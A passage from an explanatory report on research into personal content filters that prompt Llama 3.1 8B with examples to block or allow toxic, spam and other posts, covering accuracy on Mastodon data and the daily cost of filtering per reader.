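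They then simulated three requests that a user might make:

- To block a new category, they removed all toxic examples from the prompt and asked Llama to catch toxic comments anyway. It caught over 98% once the prompt held enough examples of spam and negative sentiment. Llama had surely met toxic comments in its original training, so this is weak evidence about truly new kinds of harm.
- To unblock a category, they added toxic comments labelled harmless. One or two were enough in a short prompt, but their effect faded as the prompt gained examples of other harmful text. With eight such comments and a sentence redefining toxicity as acceptable, Llama let through about 99% even alongside 128 other examples.
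- To block variations on one post, they randomly altered its words. A single altered copy in the prompt raised the catch rate above 99% for toxic comments, but four heavily altered copies of a spam message pushed it below 90%.

Real posts were harder to classify. On 3,000 posts from the social network Mastodon, Llama wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless ones when given examples from public datasets. Using labelled Mastodon posts as examples didn't help until the researchers added a written reason for each label. The false-alarm rate then fell to 1.9%, but recall dropped from 88% to 80%.

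Personal filters also require more computation, because each post must be classified once per reader instead of once for the whole platform. A prompt with 128 examples of about 50 tokens each is roughly 6,500 tokens long. At that length, filtering 500 posts a day for one reader on GPT-6 Luna would cost about 33 cents a day, or $10 a month. Llama 3.1 8B can run on a good home computer, which avoids the fee and keeps the user's choices private.
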